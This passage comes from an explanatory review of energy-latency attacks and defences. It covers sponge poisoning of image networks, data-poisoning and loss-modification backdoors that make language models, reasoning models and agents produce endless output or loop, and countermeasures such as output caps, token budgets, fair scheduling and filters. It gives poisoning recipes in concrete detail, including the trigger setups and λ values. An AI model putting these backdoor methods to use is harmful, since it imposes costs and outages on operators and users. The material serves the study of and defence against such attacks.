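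| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 78.0% | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 |

Poisoning raised energy use by 23% to 57%. The largest increase was for VGG16 on CelebA, and it was close to the maximum, since a network with no zeros at all would have used 59% more energy than the clean one. On CIFAR-10, poisoning removed about two-thirds of the energy saving from zeros. These increases are much larger than those from sponge images, probably because the attacker can adjust every layer of the network instead of just the input.

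A customer who checks only accuracy would accept most of these networks. On CelebA, the poisoned networks were more accurate than the clean ones. Cinà and colleagues suggest that using more neurons, each with a smaller value, helped the networks generalise.

The customer could also set a limit on energy use, but the clean networks' energy use ranged from 0.627 to 0.767, so the right limit is hard to know without first training a clean network. An attacker who knows the limit can lower λ to stay below it. The limit would still reduce the harm by capping the extra energy.

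To repair a network, Cinà and colleagues reversed the sign of the energy term and continued training, so that training penalized non-zero activations. This worked well on CelebA, where the repaired networks used less energy than the clean ones. An honest developer could use the same objective to save energy. On traffic signs, however, the repaired VGG16 lost about three percentage points of accuracy and still used far more energy than the clean network.

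The repair took 100 passes through the training data, as many as the original training. With only a few passes, the network still used too much energy or lost accuracy. A customer who hired someone else to train the model because they lacked computing power probably can't run this repair either, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that discarding the model makes more sense.

### Why the hardware matters

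Like sponge images, the attack removes the saving a chip makes by skipping multiplications by zero, so it has nothing to remove on a chip that performs every multiplication. Gu and colleagues point out that the standard software for GPUs generally doesn't skip individual zeros. The increases in the table are for a simulated chip that skips them, and Cinà and colleagues did not measure energy or running time on a physical device.

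In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried the attack on phones. They poisoned two versions of the small classifier MobileNet and ran them continuously on a recent chip (the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1) and an older one (the Snapdragon 845). On the newer chip, a clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery, and the two most strongly poisoned versions used 20% and 21%. On the older chip, battery use rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. They argue that newer chips are more vulnerable because they have better accelerators.

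The phones' own power readings support this less. On the newer chip, the most strongly poisoned MobileNetV3 drew about 12% more power than the clean one but finished about 9% sooner. Multiplying power by time, excluding the warm-up period, gives only about 2% more energy than the clean model. The same calculation gives about 4% less for the next most strongly poisoned version. With MobileNetV2, battery use rose from 16% to 20% while the measured power fell slightly. The battery percentages are coarse, and the newer chip slows down when it gets hot, so the study is weak evidence that sponge poisoning drains real phones.

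### Editing a finished network

An attacker may be able to skip the training altogether. *The SpongeNet Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) describes an attack that edits the parameters of a trained network. This can work because raising β in a filter's batch normalisation lowers the threshold that the filter's output has to exceed, so fewer values become zero.

*The SkipSponge attack* (2025), by te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, describes an attack of this kind that needs only a few data samples. In the first version of the paper, the attacker needed access to only 1% of the dataset, and energy use rose by up to 11%. The attack is less effective than Cinà and colleagues' attack at its strongest, but anyone who can download a network, alter it and pass it on could try it.

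*Energy-Latency Attacks* lists other training-stage attacks. Some reduce sparsity only for images with a trigger, and others keep early-exit networks from stopping early. Most need full control of training, but EfficFrog, one of the early-exit attacks, needs only partial control.

### Language models that don't stop

For a language model, the attacker can make the output longer instead, which costs more on any hardware. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, began by asking seven models for very long outputs, such as a word repeated thousands of times. The answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answers in its fine-tuning data. (Newer models seem to have a higher ceiling, since Feiglin and colleagues' plain requests often reached 5,000 tokens.)

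To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service on nine normal examples and one with a long, repetitive answer. The longer that answer was, the longer the model's answers were to other requests for repetition. Its answers to other kinds of requests, such as for long articles or computer code, stayed the same length.

They then made the poisoned answer as long as the service's limit on outputs, 16,384 tokens. The fine-tuning cost less than a dollar. On 100 requests for repetition, these were the average output lengths:

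| Model | After ten clean examples | After nine clean and one poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 489 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPT-4o mini | 584 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

The models continued to the limit regardless of how many repetitions the request specified. Their answers to ordinary requests were about as long and as good as before.

The single poisoned example was a tenth of the dataset. With five passes over the data and one example per step, it accounted for 5 of the 50 training steps, so the result doesn't show that one example would work among thousands of clean ones. The kind of text also mattered. One poisoned example of counting sometimes worked, while examples of long articles and code failed even when they made up half the dataset.

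This attack has no hidden trigger; it works only when someone asks for repetition. Gao and colleagues also planted backdoors in four open models, so that any request containing a trigger makes the output run on. They poisoned 1% (roughly 520) of the examples in Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of responses to requests with the trigger. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens.

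| Model | No poison | Normal answers without the end token | Repetitive text without the end token | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2 13B | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3 8B | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Omitting only the end-of-sequence token from the poisoned answers had no effect on three of the four models. The model still learns when to stop from the clean examples, and it doesn't learn what to write next from a normal answer that lacks the token. It does learn this from repetitive text, which has a pattern it can continue indefinitely.

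The last column is for an attacker who also changes the training loss. For poisoned examples, the attacker minimises

usual loss + λ · (1/K) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at position i and K is the number of positions. The logarithm becomes more and more negative as the probability shrinks, so training pushes the probability down everywhere in the answer. With λ at 0.001, the poisoned Llama 2 7B model still stopped after about 130 tokens. At 0.01 it wrote about 13,600, and at 0.1 it reached the limit.

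These attacks require different kinds of access. To use the single repetitive example, an attacker only needs to be able to submit fine-tuning data. To change the loss, the attacker must control the training code, and Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the finished model for others to download. They assume the same for the attack that uses repetitive text without the end token, perhaps because a fine-tuning service would normally add that token itself.

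Gao and colleagues also poisoned agents to get stuck when a trigger appeared. The attack worked in 90% to 100% of tests. Agents that write code produced a program with an endless loop after training on data that was 1% poisoned. The other agents were trained on data that was 20% poisoned. Those that use an operating system learned to issue a command that only waits, and those that use an online shop learned to keep trying to buy a product whose purchase button didn't work. The researchers counted how often the agents took these actions, but didn't measure how much time or energy they wasted. An agent that is waiting may use almost no computation, even though it is useless to its owner.

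### Longer reasoning with the same answer

In 2025, researchers developed backdoors that make reasoning models produce longer reasoning but still answer the question, which is harder to notice than a model repeating a word 10,000 times. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes poisoned examples that start with correct reasoning, add unnecessary checks and elaborations written by another language model, and end with the correct answer. The attacker can vary the number of added steps to control how much extra reasoning the poisoned model produces.

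*BadThink* (2025) compares a backdoor of this kind with OverThink, which adds a decoy to the input and leaves the model unchanged. It tests both attacks on the same mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The backdoor made the reasoning more than twice the normal median length in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for OverThink. The backdoor often produced more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, while OverThink nearly always stayed below 3,000. An attacker who can train the model should do better than one who can only add text to its input, so the comparison mostly shows how much that extra access helps.

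Unlike a gibberish backdoor, an overthinking backdoor can leave a model's answers correct while multiplying the cost of running it, so a developer who checks only the answers would miss it. Gao and colleagues planted theirs during fine-tuning, so Souly and colleagues' 250-document result does not show how much poisoned pretraining data this kind of backdoor would need.

Gao and colleagues call for defences against endless output, but their main experiments do not try repairing the model or training it further on clean data. If the longest fine-tuning answers do limit output length, later training on short answers might weaken the attack. Extra reasoning could be harder to remove this way, because training that rewards only correct answers does not favour stopping sooner.

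## When does a costly input harm a service, and what limits the cost?

Costly inputs can cause four kinds of harm: a larger bill, a drained battery, a missed deadline and slower service for other users. How bad each is depends on the system around the model, including who pays, how much time there is to spare and which limits already apply. An input that makes a model do 30 times its normal work may harm nobody if the server has spare capacity, while a much smaller increase can make a car's camera system react too late.

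### Who pays for the extra work

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, includes "Unbounded Consumption" in its 2025 list for applications that use language models. According to a Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, the problem arises when an application lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. The entry covers service outages, theft of the model and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's computing bill. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* links these attacks to the way cloud companies charge their customers.

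Suppose a shop offers a free chatbot and rents the model behind it for $1.50 per million output tokens, an example price from *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Ignoring the price of the input, 100,000 ordinary answers of 500 tokens each cost the shop $75. If an attacker gets the chatbot to write 10,000 tokens each time, the same number of answers costs the shop $1,500, and the attacker pays nothing.

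Under per-token pricing, an attacker who has an account with the model's provider pays for every extra token, so the attack makes sense only if it does enough harm to somebody else. But if the attacker hides a decoy problem in a web page, as in OverThink, whoever asks a chatbot about that page pays for the extra tokens.

With flat pricing, the provider bears the cost. At the same token price, $20 for a monthly subscription would buy about 13 million output tokens. A subscriber would need about 27,000 ordinary answers to use that many, but only about 1,300 answers of 10,000 tokens. The provider's own cost per token is presumably lower than the price, so it would start losing money somewhat later. A customer with many legitimate long tasks costs the provider as much as an attacker does.

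### Batteries and deadlines

How quickly a battery drains depends on the device's total energy use, and the model may account for only a small part of that. Suppose a device runs for 10 hours on one charge and uses a tenth of its energy on an image classifier. If an attacker supplies only sponge images that raise the classifier's energy use by 3%, the device uses 0.3% more energy and runs for about two minutes less. A language model that generates far more tokens could drain the battery much faster, but the attacker would have to keep sending it inputs.

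A deadline depends on the time for a single input, and the attack usually slows only one stage of the system. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for stages that run one after another. Let T be the normal time for the whole system, f the share of T that the attacked stage takes, and A the factor by which the attack slows that stage. The total time becomes

T · (1 + f(A − 1))

and the system misses a deadline D only if

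A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Consider a system that normally takes 50 milliseconds and has a deadline of 100. If the attacked stage accounts for a tenth of the normal running time, the attack has to slow that stage more than 11-fold to make the system miss its deadline. If the stage accounts for half, a factor of just over 3 is enough.

SlowTrack, an attack on the part of a self-driving system that follows objects from frame to frame, slowed tracking by an average factor of 454 and the whole camera system by a factor of 28. These figures imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the camera system's running time. The attack added false objects, which raised the average number being tracked from about 20 to 1,678. Because the tracker kept these objects in memory, the slowdown outlasted the images that caused it. In simulated driving, the car crashed in about 95% of tests, compared with about 30%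 for earlier attacks.

Other systems have enough time to spare. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that comparing boxes on a GPU takes at most 100 to 500 milliseconds, even with as many boxes as attacks can produce. On an ordinary processor, the time depended on how many boxes the detector could propose. One version of the YOLO detector could take two seconds, while a later version stayed under half a second.

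The ratio of attacked to normal running time can be misleading, because a deadline is an absolute time. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made a small device send every image to a server, which took about 11 milliseconds on both datasets. This was 22 times the normal time on one dataset but only 1.5 times on the other, because the device sent many of the second dataset's images to the server even without the attack.

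### Slower service for other users

A language model server works on several requests at once because a GPU can compute the next token for a whole batch in little more time than for one request. In static batching, the server starts a batch of requests together and admits no new ones until the longest answer is finished. If 15 answers have 100 tokens and one has 10,000, 15 of the 16 places in the batch sit idle 99% of the time.

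Continuous batching avoids this. After each step, the server gives the place of any finished answer to the next request in the queue. The long answer still takes up one place, but short requests keep passing through the other 15.

Wang and colleagues measured how well continuous batching protects other users. They ran an open model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU, with a batch size of 16, and attacked it with LoopLLM, which makes a model repeat itself. When 50 to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds longer, or roughly 7%. At every step, the server reads stored values for every token in every running request, so long answers increase the amount it has to read.

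Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks which only lengthen answers are largely ineffective against modern servers. Their test doesn't fully support this, because continuous batching can't create capacity. Suppose one request arrives per second and takes 5 seconds, so about 5 of the server's 16 places are in use. If half the requests now take 100 seconds, the average rises to 52.5 seconds and the server would need about 52 places. With only 16, the queue keeps growing and all users wait longer. In their mathematical argument, Wang and colleagues assume that a server with 16 places is using less than about 94% of its capacity, so their measurements probably apply to servers with spare capacity. They also found that an attacker can severely delay other users by exhausting the server's shared memory.

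How full a service is can matter more than the amplification factor. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the time the work itself takes and ρ is the share of capacity in use. If an attack multiplies the load by 2.16, a service at 30% of capacity goes to 65% and its response time doubles. A service at 45% goes to 97%, and its response time rises about 20-fold.

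The factor of 2.16 comes from GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small device handles easy inputs and sends the rest to a model in the cloud. When the cloud service was already near capacity, the attack raised the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

Ordinary demand can also disrupt a service. In their survey of resource-consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues attribute disruptions after the launch of DeepSeek-R1 to heavy traffic and to reasoning that took more computation than expected. Their source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so the explanation is uncertain.

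### Cut-offs based on ordinary inputs

The researchers who introduced sponge examples suggested that, before a model goes into service, operators measure how much time or energy it takes to process ordinary inputs and base a cut-off on the results. An input that exceeds the cut-off produces an error, so the operator doesn't have to recognise the attack.

In the English–German test, a cut-off at 30 joules would have reduced the largest possible factor from 28 to 3.5. An attacker could still send inputs just below the cut-off, but would need about eight times as many to use the same energy.

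A lower cut-off stops more of the attack but also more ordinary work. If 99% of ordinary requests stay below it, a service that receives a million of them a day returns 10,000 errors. If the cut-off is based on time, an attack that slows the server could also push other people's requests over the limit. Limiting tokens or operations instead avoids this problem.

Cut-offs protect a battery better than they protect a real-time system, which still needs an answer when the work is stopped early. Gu and colleagues describe a test of batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds as defences for a chain of models. Under attack, the operator had to either accept a collapse in the amount of data processed or discard 96.7% of the data.

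### Limits on output and reasoning

The most direct limit for a language model is a maximum number of output tokens. The software enforces it regardless of the prompt, but operators often set it far higher than ordinary use requires. Gu and colleagues cite a check of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, although typical translations are much shorter.

Translation has a natural limit on output length, since a 20-word sentence shouldn't become a 500-word one, but reasoning has no such limit. Capping output at 5,000 tokens would cut the average output for ReasoningBomb's puzzles by almost three-quarters, but it would also stop the model before it reached an answer on many contest problems. The operator would then have paid for 5,000 tokens, and the user would get no answer.

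An operator could instead give harder questions a larger budget. Gu and colleagues prefer this to a single fixed limit, but it may help less against attacks that make a problem look hard, because those prompts would get the larger budget too.

Several methods encourage a model to write less without enforcing a limit. The simplest is a fixed reminder to answer concisely. Feiglin and colleagues tried it on the same nine models they had tested with plain requests for long text. It shortened the responses to most kinds of attack, but had less effect on requests for text that splits into unusually many tokens. They also added the reminder to ordinary messages and had a language model judge whether each answer was complete. The table shows results for five of the nine.

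| Model | Average tokens, without and with the reminder | Complete answers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

GPT-5 lost no complete answers but also saved the least. On the other models, most of the complete answers that were lost became partial ones. The judge may have marked some short answers down for leaving out detail that the user didn't need, so the real loss could be smaller.

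Developers can also train or adjust a model to reason more briefly. Gu and colleagues cite a method called CoT-Valve, which shortened reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. That is good for ordinary use, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a prompt designed to prolong its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues find the same gap in most work on excessive reasoning, which aims to save money on ordinary questions.

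### Limits before and after the expensive step

A limit can also be in the wrong place. In a September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits the work entering an expensive step, from an emission cap, which limits the results leaving it.

Capping the number of candidate boxes limits an object detector's work in comparing them only if the cap applies before the comparisons. With the 19,000 or so boxes that Groundswell produced, the detector may make about 180 million comparisons. If it compares only the 1,000 boxes with the highest confidence, it makes at most 499,500. If it compares all 19,000 and then reports only the best ten, it may still make 180 million.

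After sorting, the software could stop comparing once it had found ten boxes to keep, which would take at most about 190,000 comparisons. But Ultralytics, a widely used detection package, finishes the whole comparison step before it limits the number of results.

Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit on reported boxes from 300 to 10 and tested it against four attacks. Under attack, the detector had reported 152 to 300 boxes. With the lower limit it reported 6 to 8, close to the normal 5. This reduces the work for whatever uses the boxes next, but does not show that the detector itself ran faster. They chose 10 because no image in their dataset contained more objects, but on a crowded street the same limit would discard real pedestrians.

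A language model runs its network once for each token it writes, so a limit on output length also limits the number of runs. An output limit doesn't restrict the work of reading a very long prompt, so the operator needs a separate limit on input length.

The best measurements of an admission cap come from TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack. It caps the number of boxes and existing objects the tracker compares at levels that 99% of ordinary frames stay below. The cap alone reduced tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. With further steps that block or remove suspicious objects, tracking time fell to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of 50-millisecond deadlines missed fell from 100% to 0.7%. The defence added about 1 millisecond per frame.

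Those further steps can also remove real objects. At a cautious setting, a standard score for tracking accuracy fell by about one point on ordinary video, but at the most aggressive setting it fell from 57.2 to 14.7. TrackShield doesn't restore accuracy during an attack, and its designers didn't test it against attackers who had adapted to it.

A cap limits only the work done after it is applied. When the same researchers tried TrackShield with another tracker, which compares the appearance of all detected objects before the cap applies, tracking still took 10.94 seconds under attack, including 10.85 seconds for the appearance comparison.

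### Budgets for each user and fair scheduling

Many services limit how many requests a user can send. At 60 requests an hour, a user who gets ordinary 500-token answers makes the service generate 30,000 tokens. An attacker who sends ReasoningBomb's puzzles, which each trigger 18,759 tokens of output, makes it generate about 1.1 million within the same limit.

A token budget corrects this. With 100,000 tokens an hour, a user can get 200 ordinary answers but only five of the long ones. PD3F, a defence for language model servers, also lowers the priority and token budget of users whose requests appear to be attacks, and ends excessive answers early. Gu and colleagues report that PD3F increased the capacity available under attack by up to 500% in tests on six models.

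Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) object in *SHIELD* that attackers can easily use many accounts, and that catching one user does not stop another from sending the same prompt. If each account has a budget of 100,000 tokens an hour, an attacker with 200 accounts can use 20 million tokens an hour. Charging for accounts or checking identities makes this harder, but a free public service may not want to do either.

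Instead of setting a fixed budget, a fair scheduler tracks how much work the server has done for each user and next serves the waiting user who has received the least. Wang and colleagues cite VTC, which applies fair queuing to language models. If 99 ordinary users and one attacker all send requests constantly, the attacker gets about 1% of the capacity, however long the answers are. When the server is quiet, fair scheduling doesn't restrict anyone. But it has the same weakness as individual budgets, because an attacker with 100 accounts would get about half the capacity against the same 99 users.

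The remaining option is a budget shared by all unverified users. Gu and colleagues describe a defence against GateDrain that combined individual budgets with priority for users who had proved their identity. This protected verified but not unverified users from a flood of fake identities. Adding a shared budget cut the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the service also rejected 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%. Devices then had to use their own smaller models for those inputs, and overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

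Agents need a budget for the whole task because one request can lead to dozens of model and tool calls, each within its own limit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends setting quotas and alerts, blocking runaway loops, and having a person approve expensive actions.

### Filters for hostile prompts

An operator can also try to reject hostile prompts before the model runs. Perplexity filters are fast and work on attacks made of strange strings, but they miss fluent prompts, such as a request for a thousand quiz questions or a hard logic puzzle.

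Sivaroopan and colleagues compared such a filter with a language model that judges prompts and with SHIELD, their own system. SHIELD first compares each prompt's meaning with a collection of known attacks, then searches the prompt for pieces of text from those attacks, and finally has a language model judge it. If an attack gets through all three checks, the system analyses it and adds it to the collection.

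They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Attack | Type of text | Perplexity filter | Language model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| EOGen | Partly fluent | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |
| GCG-DoS | Meaningless | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
| RL-GOAL | Meaningless | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |

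The perplexity filter fails on fluent attacks but does well on the others, even scoring slightly higher than SHIELD on EOGen. However, an F1 score doesn't give the rate of false alarms. A filter that catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms scores 94.7. One that catches every attack gets the same score if 10% of its alarms are false, but it would annoy many more ordinary users.

SHIELD's scores may also be lower in practice. Its collection started with 15 examples of each type of attack in the test, so the perfect score on AutoDoS doesn't show how well it would do on a new type of attack. The harmless prompts came from five standard test sets covering mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, programming and science. None of these sets consists of requests for long reports or other big tasks, the harmless prompts most likely to look like attacks.

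The first stage flags a prompt if its similarity to a known attack exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts that resemble them. Sivaroopan and colleagues chose a threshold that caused no false alarms in a set of 100 prompts. Even if all 100 had been harmless, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

The three stages took 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Catching an attack early saves most of this time, as Sivaroopan and colleagues note, but an ordinary prompt has to pass all three stages, so honest users wait almost 1.8 seconds before the protected model starts on their request. Attackers could also target the language model in the last stage, though a tight limit on its output keeps its computation down.

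Attackers can also design inputs to get past filters. ReasoningBomb reports that its puzzles got past a filter on prompts 99.8% of the time, a filter on outputs 98.7% of the time, and both together 98.4% of the time. The attack's designers ran these tests themselves, and better filters might catch more. But a filter has to distinguish hard problems sent to waste computation from hard problems sent by ordinary users, and their text may not differ. An output limit doesn't depend on making that distinction.

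### Cleaning images and retraining models

Attacks on image models usually rely on small changes to pixels, which an operator can try to remove. Gu and colleagues reported that adaptively resizing images cut the time an attacked detector spent comparing boxes by 90%. An image-cleaning method designed for other attacks also brought the number of reported boxes back to normal for four attacks on detectors.

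These attackers didn't know about the cleaning. In a test against the kind of system that GateDrain targets, attackers who took the cleaning into account when making their images defeated all twelve simple cleaning methods, including compression, blurring and added noise. At least 99.8% of the attacked images again went to the cloud.

Training on attacked inputs can help too. It raised one detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. For a language model with early exits, training on sentences with some words swapped or replaced moved the average exit under attack from layer 11.5 back to its normal level of about layer 6. But accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, which many operators would find worse than an occasional attack.

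### Designing for the worst case

If a late answer could injure someone, the safest approach is to give the system enough computing power for the most computationally demanding input it accepts. The ten-layer network with an early exit described earlier would need to be able to run all ten layers on every image before the deadline, although the average image needs only 4.4. The early exit would still save energy, but it would no longer let the designer use a slower chip.

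A chatbot operator would struggle to afford the same policy. If answers average 500 tokens and the limit is 10,000, the operator would need roughly 20 times the normal capacity to handle every answer reaching the limit. A lower limit reduces the capacity needed, so limits and worst-case planning work best together.

If a system drops the step that an attack slows down, attackers may be able to slow down a different step. Some newer detectors don't compare boxes, so the number of boxes hardly affects how long they take. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called TrackFlood, which overloads the tracker that uses such a detector's output. With a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame, pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 caused no missed deadlines, but changes of up to 32 caused sustained misses.

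Testing may miss the slowest possible input. Memory traffic, heat and other programs on the same chip also affect how long an input takes, so Gu and colleagues distinguish a measured maximum from a proven one. A car also needs a safe fallback for when an answer is late, such as slowing to a stop. The fallback can prevent a crash, but an attacker who can trigger it at will can still stop the car.
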